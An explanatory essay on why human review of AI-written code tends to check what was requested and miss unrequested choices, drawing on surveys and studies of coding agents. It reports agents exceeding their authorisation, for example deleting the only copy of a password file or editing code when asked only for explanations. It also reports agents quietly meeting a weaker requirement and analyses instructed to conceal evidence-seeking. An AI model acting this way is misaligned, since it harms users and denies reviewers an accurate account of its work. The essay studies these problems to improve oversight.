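# Why human review of AI work checks what was asked and misses what was silently decided

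## What a reviewer of AI work is asked to check

A person who asks an AI system for a piece of work specifies a few points and leaves many others open. The system decides the open points, usually without mentioning them. A human reviewer then accepts the result or sends it back. One suspicion is that reviewers compare the result with the instruction, find everything that was requested, and approve the work along with a number of choices that no person ever considered.

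The suspicion applies to contracts, spreadsheets and research reports as much as to computer programs. Most of the evidence comes from software because programmers reviewed each other's work in writing long before AI systems wrote any code, and anyone can read the records on public sites such as GitHub.

Software teams have standard terms for these steps. The *request* is the instruction a person gives the AI, such as a typed prompt, a ticket in a task tracker or a longer task description. A *coding agent* is an AI system that reads a codebase (all the source files of a product), edits files and runs commands to complete the task. The *change* is the set of edits it submits for review. The agent or the developer who started it opens a *pull request*, a proposal to merge the change into the codebase, with a title, a description and a place for review comments. Reviewers usually see the change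 as a diff, which marks added and removed lines. They comment, ask for corrections or approve. After approval, the change goes into the codebase and eventually reaches customers.

### One request and what came back

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks a coding agent to "let users export their order history as a CSV file". (CSV, for comma-separated values, is a plain-text table format that any spreadsheet program can open.) The agent finds the page where customers see their past orders, adds an export button, writes the code that builds the file and runs the tests. The pull request is titled "Add CSV export to order history". A reviewer tries the button on a test account, opens the file, sees the right orders and approves.

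This reviewer looked only at *requested items*, which are properties of the work stated in the request that a reviewer can check directly. The change also contains six *silent decisions*, which are choices in the work that the request did not settle and nobody pointed out to the reviewer.

| Requested item | Silent decisions in the same part of the work |
| --- | --- |
| Users can export their order history | An export stops at 10,000 rows |
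| The file contains the user's orders | Cancelled orders count as orders; each row includes an email address |
| The file is in CSV format | A new software library writes the file; dates appear in UTC, the world's reference time; a rewritten version of a shared date function produces them |

A reviewer could find all six decisions in the diff. The row cap is probably a single line containing the number 10,000, but nothing marks that line as a choice among alternatives. Adding one sentence to the pull request description ("exports stop at 10,000 rows") would remove the row cap from the list of silent decisions, even though the code would be the same.

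Reviewers can also find it hard to establish what was requested. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) points out that the intent behind an agent's change is often recorded in conversation logs and plans but not stated explicitly alongside the code. For example, if the developer told the agent in a chat window to use UTC, the time zone is not a silent decision by the definition above, but a colleague who reviews the change with only the ticket open cannot know that.

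### Three kinds of silent decision

The agent could not have avoided two of the six choices. It had to give dates and times in some time zone, and it had to either include cancelled orders or leave them out. These choices are *gaps*, points that the request left open and any working export has to settle.

The email addresses, the new library and the rewritten date function are *additions* that nobody needed. Many programming languages come with tools for writing CSV files, so the export probably didn't need a new library. The rewritten date function is also an *over-edit*, a change the task did not need. The agent could have called the old function, or written a small new one for the export, without changing code that other parts of the product use.

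The cap of 10,000 rows is a *substitution*, because the developer asked for the order history and the agent met an easier requirement instead. The cap may be sensible engineering, since a very large export can time out or exhaust the server's memory, and the thorough solution (building the file in the background, then notifying the customer) takes considerably more work. But the usual checks will not expose the substitution, because the export is complete on a test account with 40 orders.

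A rough way to classify a doubtful choice is to imagine removing it. If something else would have to replace it, the choice filled a gap. If the work would satisfy the request just as well without it, the choice was an addition. A substitution shows up only when someone tests the work on a case that strains it, here a customer with more than 10,000 orders. The distinctions are not sharp. Somebody had to pick the file's columns, so one could call the email column an unlucky way of filling a gap. One could also object that "order history" already meant the whole history, which would make the cap a failure to do the task rather than a silent decision. The three kinds are useful mainly because each needs a different response from a reviewer. A gap needs a question to the requester, an addition often just needs deleting, and a substitution needs a harder test case.

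*From Code Review to Code Critique* uses a broader term, "agentic drift", for an agent's departure from what the developer originally intended, and argues that current review tools have no mechanism for detecting it. The term covers additions and substitutions fairly well but fits gaps badly, since a developer who never thought about time zones had no intention for the agent to depart from.

### When a silent decision matters

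An agent that stopped to ask about every open point would be close to useless. The export needed a file name, a button label, a column order and dozens of variable names. If asked about any of these, the developer would most likely have said "whatever you think best". Often the codebase already has a convention that the agent can follow. Most silent decisions are therefore harmless, and not having to make them is much of the point of delegating.

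A silent decision is *consequential* when the requester, if asked, would have wanted to make it personally or would have made it differently. A decision can meet one condition without the other. The shop's owner might agree that UTC is the right choice and still have wanted to be asked, because the accountant works from these files. An order that a New York customer places at 11:30 p.m. on 31 December has a UTC date of 1 January, so the accountant's spreadsheet puts it in the following year.

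The other five can go wrong in similarly ordinary ways. If the price column includes cancelled orders, anyone who adds it up gets too high a total. If several people share an account, the email column may show each of them the others' addresses. Someone at the shop will have to keep the new library up to date for as long as the feature exists. If invoices rely on the same date function, the rewrite can alter them, and a reviewer thinking about exports has no particular reason to open one. A customer with 14,000 orders receives a file that looks complete but is missing some of them.

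Each of these depends on some fact about the shop that is not in the request and may not be in the code. At a shop whose biggest customer has placed 300 orders, the cap will never matter. The same line of code can therefore matter at one company and not at another, so a raw count of silent decisions is a poor measure of the problem. To count the decisions that matter, a researcher has to ask requesters what they would have wanted or guess for them, and a reviewer who did not write the request is also guessing.

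### Who reviews AI-written code

By most accounts, people still review AI work, although the figures vary considerably.

LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe for its *AI Code Review Report 2026*. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits from a finding that human reviewers are struggling. Kerner (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* that 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges. In the same survey, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, so many teams must be doing both.

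"Manually review" covers a wide range of effort. In Kerner's account of the survey, 58% of respondents said they understand the intent of AI-generated code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. A reviewer in the larger group would know what the export button is for but might not have considered what happens at row 10,001.

Public records often show no review of agents' work, but a developer who reads an agent's diff on a laptop and then merges it may leave no trace. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had written on GitHub, in projects with at least 100 stars (a rough mark of popularity), and found no recorded review for 61%. Of the pull requests that did have one, 59% had only AI reviewers, 31% had both AI and human reviewers, and 10% had only humans.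 In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, the agents' work had a recorded review slightly more often (71% against 65%). The larger difference was in who reviewed it, with humans alone reviewing 8% of the agents' reviewed pull requests and 25% of the human ones.

The trend in unreviewed merges is also unclear. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, followed a sample of public projects over time. The share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written ones. But Osmani, in *Agentic Code Review*, cites data from the vendor Faros showing a 31.3% rise in pull requests merged without any review. Neither figure is strong evidence of a trend. Agarwal and colleagues warn that such results can change direction under equally defensible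 methods. The results depend heavily on whether the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer or as an author checking their own work.

In the same study, 40.1% of agent pull requests were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent, compared with 21.5% for the equivalent in human-written work. Only the requester knows what they would have wanted, so in principle nobody is better placed to object to the row cap. But the requester is also the person most likely to read with the original request in mind, and so may overlook choices it didn't mention. Which effect is stronger is an empirical question.

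Some teams are already dropping human approval for routine changes. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which announced Anthropic's AI reviewer, described approval as "still a human call". By October 2026, the team that builds Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, no longer required human approval for every change. In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Wang (2026) explains that Claude runs the tests, a second agent reads the diff in a fresh context, and further automated reviews check for bugs and security problems. A classifier then decides from the risk whether no person, one person or two must approve the change. Between June and September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. That is a good result for bugs but weaker evidence about silent decisions, because a team reverts only the mistakes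 somebody notices, and a customer whose export stops at 10,000 rows may not notice for a long time.

### The thesis as three claims

The suspicion about reviewers contains three separate claims, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

1. *The frequency claim*: AI work contains many consequential silent decisions.
2. *The checklist claim*: reviewers use the request as their checklist.
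3. *The causal claim*: this use of the request causes reviewers to miss such decisions.

Measurements of how often AI does unrequested work are only partial evidence for the frequency claim, because the requester may welcome an addition or not care about it.

The checklist claim is about *checking against the request*, which means asking whether each requested item is present and correct. There is some direct evidence that developers review this way. In the survey behind *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 63% of developers said they compare an agent's output with the requirements, 56% said they inspect the diff, and 53% said they concentrate on understanding the approach behind the change. Only 21% said they rely on another developer. Published advice also supports this kind of review. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* leaves the search for bugs to automated passes and has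 human reviewers judge whether a change carries out its plan and whether its risks are tolerable. The programmer Kent Beck, in *Party of one for code review*, wants a check that amounts to "You asked for X. This code does Y. Are you sure?"

Many reviewers also have little other guidance. Only 14% of LeadDev's respondents said their organisations have clearly defined and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. *Trust-calibrated code review* (2026), a study conducted with the toolmaker JetBrains, notes that no validated end-to-end workflow exists for reviewing agents' multi-file changes.

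Still, reviewers seem to look beyond the requested items, so the strong version of the checklist claim is probably wrong. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 57% of the developers said that when a pull request has a lot of AI-generated code, they pay more attention to whether the change is unnecessarily large or complex, which is a way of looking for additions. Beck names a second purpose of review, keeping the structure of the code manageable, which a request for a CSV export would not mention. It is more plausible that reviewers check the request most systematically and give everything else whatever attention is left. The 57% figure comes from developers' own reports of their habits, though, so it cannot show where their attention actually goes.

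The causal claim is the hardest of the three to establish, because reviewers have many other reasons to miss things. In the same survey, 55% found large or multi-file changes difficult to review, 51% found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents. Only 18% of LeadDev's respondents said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how far the effects of a change will reach. Any of these problems could cause a reviewer to miss the row cap, even if the request had no influence on what they checked.

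Separating the explanations requires an experiment in which some reviewers work from the request, others review the same change without seeing it, and everything else stays equal. If both groups miss the cap equally often, the claim that the request causes reviewers to miss it is wrong for that change, even if consequential silent decisions are common and reviewers do tick off the requested items. If reviewers miss the cap because they are short of time, they need fewer or smaller changes to review, and advice to look beyond the request would mostly give them more to read.

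## What AI agents decide without being asked

The claim that AI work contains many consequential silent decisions depends on how often agents settle points the request left open and how often the requester would have settled them differently. There is a fair amount of evidence on the first, but most studies cover one kind of decision each, and they count such different things that averaging their percentages would not make sense.

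### Guessing unstated requirements

An agent has to fill the gaps in a request, and a good guess saves the requester trouble. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often language models guess right on three tasks: explaining a piece of code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For each task they compiled 20 requirements that a developer might have, such as "warn about the weather" for the travel adviser. They drew candidate requirements from published prompts, an AI model's brainstorming and errors in earlier outputs, and kept a candidate if at least one of three human annotators considered it important.

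The researchers then wrote prompts that each stated 10 of the 20 requirements, rotating the selection so that every requirement appeared in some prompts and not in others. A script or a language model checked each output against all 20, so the researchers could compare how often a model met the same requirement when the prompt stated it and when it didn't.

Omitting a requirement lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average and by 93.1% at worst. Models still met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time in 41.1% of cases, where a case is one requirement under one combination of model and prompt. The 41.1% is a share of cases, not of outputs, so in the remaining 58.9% a model might have met the requirement in nine outputs out of ten or in none.

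The average combines very different rates for different types of requirement. Models reliably guessed 70.7% of requirements about format, such as putting a summary at the top, probably because most users want the same thing and training has built it in. They reliably guessed only 22.9% of conditional requirements, which apply only in some situations. The weather warning is one example, and another is the treatment of cancelled orders in the CSV export, which matters only for customers who have cancelled something. A reviewer who tries out the work on one or two examples is also least likely to run into these requirements.

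The guesses were unstable too. The rate at which models met a requirement varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt when the prompt omitted it as when the prompt stated it. After a model update, performance on 5.9% of unstated requirements fell by more than 20%, almost double the figure for stated ones. Of two GPT-4o versions released in 2024, for example, the later one was 48% less likely to produce text that a reader could skim. A reviewer may therefore stop checking something the agent has always handled correctly, and then miss the error when the agent stops handling it, even though the request hasn't changed.

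Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, o3-mini and several versions of Llama 3. Of the three models they compared directly, o3-mini guessed best, at 44.7%. All the models tested are far behind current ones, so the rates are probably higher now. Models have likely improved more at guessing formats and conventions than conditional requirements, since a better model still cannot know a fact about the requester's business that appears nowhere in its instructions.

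Stating every requirement did not work well for these models, because their accuracy on the stated requirements fell by up to 19% as the list grew, with the largest drops in the smaller models. Newer models can probably follow longer lists, but somebody still has to think of each requirement first, and people seem to be poor at judging which ones are worth writing down. Models reliably met 65.2% of the requirements taken from developers' real prompts without being told.

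### Choosing the structure of a program

Coding agents fill much larger gaps than these. When a developer asks for "a todo app with auth" (a login system), the agent chooses the database, the login method and where the app runs. *Architecture Without Architects* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) surveys six coding tools and identifies five mechanisms by which agents make such choices.

1. *Model selection.* Different models write differently structured code, so a developer who picks another model from a menu also changes the design.
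2. *Task decomposition.* Some agents divide a job among sub-agents that each work on particular files, and this division tends to become the division of the program into modules.
3. *Default configuration.* Developers can write rules that constrain the agent. Without them, it falls back on whatever was common in its training data.
4. *Scaffolding and autonomous generation.* A project template already fixes the framework, database, login system and hosting. An autonomous agent can settle all of these in response to one prompt.
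5. *Integration protocols.* The tool's way of connecting to outside services becomes the finished product's way of connecting to them.

A reviewer could spot the new database in a diff, but the diff would not show which model the agent chose or how it divided work among sub-agents. Those choices may affect the whole change.

Konrad and colleagues used Claude Code with its default settings to build a customer-service chatbot three times, to illustrate how much depends on the prompt. All three chatbots used the same language model to talk to customers.

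| What the prompt asked for | Main components of the result | Size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers to product questions from a list of frequently asked questions | A loader for the list, a chat handler | 141 lines, 2 files |
| Answers in a fixed JSON structure (a machine-readable text format), with validation | A validation schema, a retry mechanism, substitute answers for failures | 472 lines, 4 files |
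| An agent that can search a knowledge base, look up accounts and hand over to a person | A registry of tools, a loop that calls them, an SQLite database | 827 lines, 6 files |

The growth from 141 to 827 lines of code is weak evidence of silent decisions, because the prompts asked for different capabilities. A chatbot that looks up customer accounts needs more code than one that answers from a fixed list, whoever writes it. Konrad and colleagues call the demonstration an illustration and not experimental proof. They built only one chatbot per prompt, so it is also unclear how much the code would change if the agent ran the same prompt again.

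The more relevant choices are inside each version. All three chatbots run on Express, a popular web framework, although the prompts, as the paper summarises them, don't mention a framework. When the language model in the second chatbot returns a badly formed answer, the program retries after increasing delays and eventually gives a substitute answer. It could instead have shown an error message or called a member of staff. The request for structured answers did not specify which to do, and a company might well care which its customers see. Konrad and colleagues recommend repeating the test with prompts that prescribe as little as possible, to isolate such choices.

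### Edits the task did not need

Agents' changes are usually larger than the changes developers make for the same task. The extra lines could be tests that the reviewer is glad to have, so size alone doesn't prove over-editing, though many people think it does. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) investigated this in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* by breaking changes into parts.

The study began with 7,660 changes by 18 models, all of which had passed the tests for their tasks. A program split each change into blocks of adjacent changed lines, undid one block, reran the tests and put the block back before trying the next. A block counted as needed if the tests failed without it and unneeded if they still passed. Each change's score was the share of its blocks that were needed, so a change with four blocks of code, one of them unneeded, would score 0.75. This automates the method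 of classifying a doubtful choice by imagining its removal.

Most of the changes were for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real Python projects. On average, 11% of the code blocks in an agent's change were unneeded, compared with about 14% in the developers' own solutions. The agents changed a median of 2.33 times as many lines as the developers, but tests made up 61% of the extra edits and documentation another 13%. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks that mostly involve building features, about 20% of the agents' code blocks were unneeded, compared with 21.5% for developers. Most of the extra edits on these tasks were code.

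So agents do not obviously over-edit more than people do. The unneeded code is still a problem for reviewers, because most of it affects the program's behaviour. The researchers tested the unneeded blocks from SWE-bench Verified with small scripts that called the code on various inputs, and 89% of the blocks they could check made a difference. A typical block might report or hide an error on an input close to those the task was about.

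These unneeded code blocks also probably look like part of the solution, so reviewers cannot rely on appearance to spot them. Agents wrote 83% of the 3,987 blocks while writing the fix itself, and only 154 while exploring or debugging.

The 11% calls for caution because "unneeded" means only that the tests pass without the block. Code that handles an empty file may be valuable even if no test uses one. The same tests classified 33% of all the developers' code blocks as unneeded. (The share across all blocks is higher than the average per change because long changes contain more unneeded blocks.) Goel and colleagues therefore added a second check, which also counts a block as needed if it produces behaviour that the developers' solution has too. Under this check, only 3% of the developers' blocks were unneeded, and agents scored 4.5 percentage points worse than developers instead of 2.3 points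 better. But the second check favours developers, since their own solution defines what counts as needed, so it is hard to say from these results whether agents or developers over-edit more.

The other reason is that the method detects unneeded additions but misses choices the agent made where the request left something unspecified. The code that writes dates in UTC would count as needed if the export failed without it, even though nobody asked for UTC. An agent can therefore write little unneeded code and still make many silent decisions.

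Some models over-edit much more than others. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved about the same share of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded code blocks per task and Sonnet left 0.34. The problem shows little sign of disappearing as models improve, since the models that solved more tasks on DeepSWE left more unneeded code. When the researchers asked the agents to justify every piece of their finished changes and drop whatever they could not justify, the agents found only 35.5% of the unneeded blocks.

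### Actions outside the task

An agent with access to a computer can also delete files, read credentials and alter settings. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 500 harmless requests that an agent could complete without exceeding what the user had authorised. In one scenario, the user casually asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, some project notes and an old-looking file called ".env.old", which holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest, but Claude Code, running the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted everything.

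The researchers defined the forbidden actions for each scenario in advance and logged what the agents did. They called a run overeager if the agent took any forbidden action. The agents worked without a permission system that might have stopped them.

For 76 scenarios, the researchers wrote two versions of the request, identical except that only one included a passage stating what the user had authorised. Removing the passage raised the share of runs in which Claude Code was overeager from 0.0% to 17.1% with the model GLM-4.6, from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6, and from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7. The agents seem to have been fairly good at respecting stated limits but considerably worse at inferring them when the request left them out.

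The size of this effect is uncertain. Qu and colleagues chose the 76 scenarios by hand and regard the result as an upper bound. In a larger set that also varied the style of the request, the number of distracting files and other features, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. Repeating one of the original conditions with a different random seed gave a rate of 6.6%, compared with 21.1% the first time. In a sample of 50 runs, a human agreed with 76% of the benchmark's positive verdicts, and all the disagreements came from one type of scenario.

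The software around the model made a larger difference. Across the full benchmark, Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code and 1.1% inside OpenHands, an agent framework that asks before it continues. OpenHands also completed more tasks, with a rate of 74.8% compared with 69.9% for Claude Code across the three models that the researchers ran in both.

Reading the diff carefully may not reveal decisions of this kind. Developers commonly keep password files out of version control, so deleting one would not show up in the diff. A reviewer could read every line of the pull request and approve it without learning that the file had existed.

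### What developers saw and what they checked

Benchmarks cannot show how people react to unrequested work. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 Microsoft developers use the coding agent in Cursor, a code editor, to work on 33 open issues. The developers had already contributed to the projects the issues came from, so they were well placed to judge the results. They also made the requests themselves.

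Half of all prompts did not ask for a code change, such as those in which a developer wanted an explanation of existing code. The agent made changes anyway after 38% of the prompts in this half. It also ran commands after 10% of the prompts that had not requested any. Developers were nearly three times as likely to interrupt the agent when it was running commands (61% against 21%).

One developer was pleased that the agent had "anticipated what I wanted to do". Another had to reject a change and write a second prompt telling the agent to do only what they had originally asked for. A third was reading a test log when the agent decided to run new tests, which deleted the log. In the worst case, a long series of commands damaged the working environment so badly that the developer gave up on the issue.

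The study also recorded how the developers checked the agent's work. They watched it live for 84% of prompts, and for 23% of prompts they did no further checking of the diff or the explanation. When a response included code changes, they then read the diff 67% of the time and the agent's explanation 31% of the time. They tested or debugged the code by hand in 21 of the 33 issues. They rejected code changes outright after only 10% of the responses that contained any, but 52% of their prompts about code changes asked the agent to refine something it had already done.

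These habits make it harder to say when a decision is silent. An agent may mention a row limit in the fourth paragraph of its explanation, but the developers in this study would often not have read that far. They ranked detailed explanations as the least important of the agent's features, and several complained about their length. One developer missed a link in a long response from the agent and searched the web for it.

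The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in early 2025, so the 38% may not hold for current agents. Most of the developers had never used Cursor, they all worked for one company, and they knew a researcher was watching. People's dislike of long explanations has probably changed less since then than the agents have.

### Meeting an easier requirement

Agents also depart from what the request did say. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, studied cases in which the agent knew of a better option. They borrow the word "satisficing" from the economist Herbert Simon, who used it for accepting an alternative that is good enough. By their definition, an agent satisfices on a requirement if it

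- considers an option that meets the requirement as the task description states it,
- commits to another option that does not, and
- accepts that option because it does meet the requirement under assumptions the agent has added.

Their main example involves cattrs, a Python library that converts raw data into structured objects. The task was to let the library keep the fields it could convert when others failed. A function called "refine" would later use new data to repair the failed fields "while preserving structured fields", meaning those already converted. If a customer record had a valid name and an invalid date, sending a corrected date should fix the date and leave the name unchanged.

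The agent, running DeepSeek V4 Flash, first planned to apply new data only to the failed fields, which was correct. It then noticed that a failed field would lose its original error message if the new data did not cover it. The task didn't mention these messages, but the agent decided to keep them and switched to merging all the new data with all the old. This allowed new data to overwrite fields that were already fine. In its reasoning, it called this "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The finished code failed two of the 69 tests. When the researchers made the agent reconsider, it wrote a version that kept the error messages and passed every test, so keeping the messages did not require overwriting good fields.

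This agent reinterpreted the requirement. Wang and Zhang found three other types of reason: the agent assumes that some situations the requirement covers will not arise, decides that a weaker version is good enough, or sees a conflict with another requirement and compromises on one of the two. An example of the first would be an agent that capped an export at 10,000 rows because few customers have more orders than that.

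To find such cases, the researchers stopped agents just before they started writing code and asked where they had concluded that a requirement could be handled differently. On the 113 DeepSWE tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna reported satisficing in 61 tasks and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 105. Some of these reports describe choices the agent was still undecided about. Other AI systems classified the reports, and a human settled only their disagreements. Asking for such cases may also encourage an agent to come up with some.

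GPT-5.6 Luna solved 50.2% of the tasks after reporting and reconsidering its choices, up from 44.3%, which is better evidence that some of those choices mattered. The researchers had told the agent that the people who wrote the task might revise it and wanted advice on where the description needed to change. When they asked directly instead, the improvement disappeared. Wang and Zhang explain that an agent that has accepted a choice does not treat it as a mistake, so it has nothing to report. That would also explain why such choices rarely appear in a pull request description.

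A reviewer who tested the cattrs function could have caught the mistake, but only by sending new data for a field that was already correct. The function would pass the obvious test, which is to send a correction for a field that had failed.

### Unstated choices in data analysis

Data analysis has the same problem, which researchers first documented in people. In a 2018 project, 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. The teams had made different but mostly defensible decisions, such as which other factors to adjust for.

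In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) repeated the exercise with AI agents on the football data and two other datasets. Each agent received the data, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and decided everything else, including how to clean the data and which statistical model to use. Of 4,946 analyses, 3,303 passed an AI auditor's check for validity. On a question about television news and political views, some of the analyses that passed found a negative effect and others a positive one. The researchers traced the disagreement to choices such as how many variables to adjust for and whether to combine surveys from different years.

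The analyses came from four models and five sets of instructions, some of which told the agent to look for supporting evidence, so the same request to the same agent might not produce such a wide range. The most confirmation-seeking instructions told the agent to maximise the evidence and not to mention this in its report. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between these instructions and the most sceptical ones. Merely describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible had a modest effect.

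In another test, Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one of the original human teams and let them decide whatever it left open. The results clustered around the team's own estimate, so the undocumented choices made little difference, at least in that analysis.

The agents also had to document every methodological choice, so many of these decisions were not silent. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, checked how well the documentation matched the code. They used language models to extract every decision from 204 of the AI analyses of the football data and 19 of the human ones, then looked for each decision in the accompanying report. Around 7 to 9% of the decisions were in the code but not in the report, or one or two of the nearly 18 decisions per analysis.

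That rate is not very reliable. It roughly doubled when the researchers used a different language model to compare code and report, and they do not know which model was closer to the truth. They also did not exclude decisions that the original request had settled. But few people who ask an agent for a feature or a spreadsheet tell it to document every choice, so the rate may well be higher in ordinary work. When Balaji and colleagues tried to recover the decisions from the reports alone, they found about 64% of those in the AI analyses and 53% of those in the human ones, so by that measure the agents documented their work somewhat better than the people did.

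Chatbots also make such choices when they answer ordinary questions. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) points out that the answer depends on hidden decisions about how to frame the question, what to assume and what to value. Readers usually have no code in which to look up these decisions.

### Whether the requester would have objected

None of these rates measures how often a requester would have objected. The studies mostly use substitutes of varying quality for the requester's opinion. Yang and colleagues counted a requirement if at least one of three annotators voted for it. Goel and colleagues used tests and the developers' own solutions, and acknowledge that only human judgements could show whether a reviewer would remove the flagged code. Qu and colleagues wrote down in advance what the user had authorised. Hardly anyone would dispute their verdict on deleting the only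 copy of a password file, but few decisions in an ordinary pull request are so clear.

The developers in the study by Kumar and colleagues welcomed some unrequested changes and resented others. One said of a fix, "it works, but its not really what I want". The researchers did not count how often this happened, and a count based on spontaneous complaints would have missed every decision the developers didn't notice.

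A reviewer who ignores silent decisions is using limited time sensibly if requesters would object to one in a hundred of them, but is missing many objectionable decisions if requesters would object to one in five. The available evidence is enough to conclude that agents make many silent decisions, but not to tell which of these rates is closer to the truth.

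## How the request and the layout of a change steer the reviewer

A reviewer who opens the pull request for the CSV export first sees the title, then the agent's description and perhaps a link to the original ticket. Below them, the review tool lists the changed files, usually in alphabetical order, along with any comments from other reviewers. So before reading any code, the reviewer knows what the change is supposed to do and has an order in which to read the files.

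This helps people understand unfamiliar code. It might also keep them from noticing the row cap, which appears in neither the title nor the ticket. Researchers have studied each of these influences separately, but mostly with human-written code and ordinary bugs, so applying their results to silent decisions takes some guesswork.

### Reading code next to its prompt

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026) provides the closest look at how reviewers use a request. The researchers recorded the eye movements of 32 software practitioners while they reviewed code, then interviewed them. The practitioners came from 20 organisations and had worked in the industry for seven years on average.

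Each participant reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, presented as pull requests. The researchers asked participants to imagine a company that let developers use an internal chatbot if they labelled the code it wrote. Two of the four files had one or two passages labelled this way. In fact, people had written all of the code, which came from versions of two popular open-source projects that predate the release of ChatGPT. The labels appeared in different files for different participants, so the researchers could compare how people read the same passage with and without a label.

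The researchers measured total fixation time and saccade length. A *fixation* is a moment when the eye rests on one spot, and the total time in fixations indicates how long a person spends on a passage. A *saccade* is the jump from one fixation to the next. Short jumps suggest close reading, and long ones suggest skimming.

Participants spent longer on passages with a label. They took about 5 extra seconds on a six-line passage that normally took 15, and about 15 extra seconds (60% more) on a 25-line passage, but the difference was negligible for very short passages. The length of the jumps did not change. Many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but Khojah and colleagues conclude that they spent more time on it without reading it more closely. That may be slightly unfair, since a person who reads a passage twice makes jumps of the same length both times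 and has arguably been more thorough.

It is also unclear why participants took longer. The label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, so they may have slowed down because they distrusted AI or because they could compare the code with the prompt. The experiment had no label without a prompt.

The researchers included the prompt mainly to make the label look realistic, but 14 of the 32 participants said they used it in their review. Five treated it as a requirement, seven as documentation and two as both.

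Reviewers who treated the prompt as a requirement checked the prompt and the code against each other. If the two did not match, some wondered whether the AI had made a mistake or the developer had asked for the wrong thing. One engineer described asking the author, "did you actually intend to have this code".

Reviewers who treated the prompt as documentation usually read it first to learn what the code was for, then moved on to the code and rarely went back. Some also reviewed the prompt itself, and one commented that it was unclear.

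Either habit could miss the use of JSON in one of the labelled passages. The prompt asked for code that converts data to UTF-8 (a standard text encoding) and sets the headers of a message to a web server. The code also converted some of the data to JSON, a format the prompt did not mention. A reviewer who looks back and forth between the prompt and the code can confirm that the data end up in UTF-8 and that the code sets a header, but the prompt gives no reason to ask whether the server expects JSON. A reviewer who reads the prompt as documentation could miss the JSON too, because that description of the code leaves it out.

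The experiment shows that some reviewers check code against the request, but not whether the prompt made them miss more. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in all four files, but only to make the task realistic. They told participants that the study would not assess their performance, and they did not score who found what. Checking against the prompt could even have helped, since it is a good way to find places where the AI misunderstood the request.

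The experiment also cannot show how common it is for reviewers to use the prompt as a requirement. Seven of 32 participants did so, whereas most developers surveyed for *From Delegation to Action Approval* said they compare an agent's output with the requirements. But those developers were describing their general habits, while the experiment's participants saw the prompt as one line in a code comment that nobody had told them to use.

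Beliefs about AI also affected what some reviewers looked for. Twelve participants said they judged the labelled code by different criteria. Those who trusted AI more expected its logic to be sound and looked for poor style or inconsistency with the rest of the code, while those who trusted it less looked mainly for logical errors. One game developer said that strangely complex code probably had a reason behind it if a person wrote it, but would immediately look odd if it came from an AI. That attitude could help reviewers catch silent decisions, because a reviewer who doubts there was a reason is more likely to ask for one.

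### Anchoring is a different problem

People sometimes call the influence of a request *anchoring*. Strictly, anchoring means that a later judgement shifts toward a value or description seen first. In the classic demonstration, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, then asked them what share of the United Nations' members were African countries. Higher numbers on the wheel led to higher estimates, even though the wheel had nothing to do with the question.

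Anchoring distorts a reviewer's judgement of something they are already considering, whereas checking a change against the request affects what they consider at all. A reviewer who notices the row cap may take it too lightly because the description called the change "low-risk", and removing those words might help. It would not help a reviewer who judged the quality of the export button perfectly but never thought about the cap.

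Anchoring affects how people rate code. In *The Mind Is a Powerful Place*, Wyrich, Preikschat and colleagues (2020) gave 43 students three Java methods to work through and displayed a made-up "understandability" score next to each. Some students always saw a 4 and others always saw an 8, on a scale where 10 meant very hard to understand. The students then rated the methods themselves. Their summed ratings averaged 15.40 out of 30 in the group that saw a 4 and 20.83 in the group that saw an 8, a large difference of almost two points per method.

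The students also had to work out what each method would return for five inputs and what it should return according to its documentation. Both groups scored 0.37 out of 1 on a combined measure of speed and accuracy. So the false score changed the students' opinion of the code but had no detectable effect on how well they understood it.

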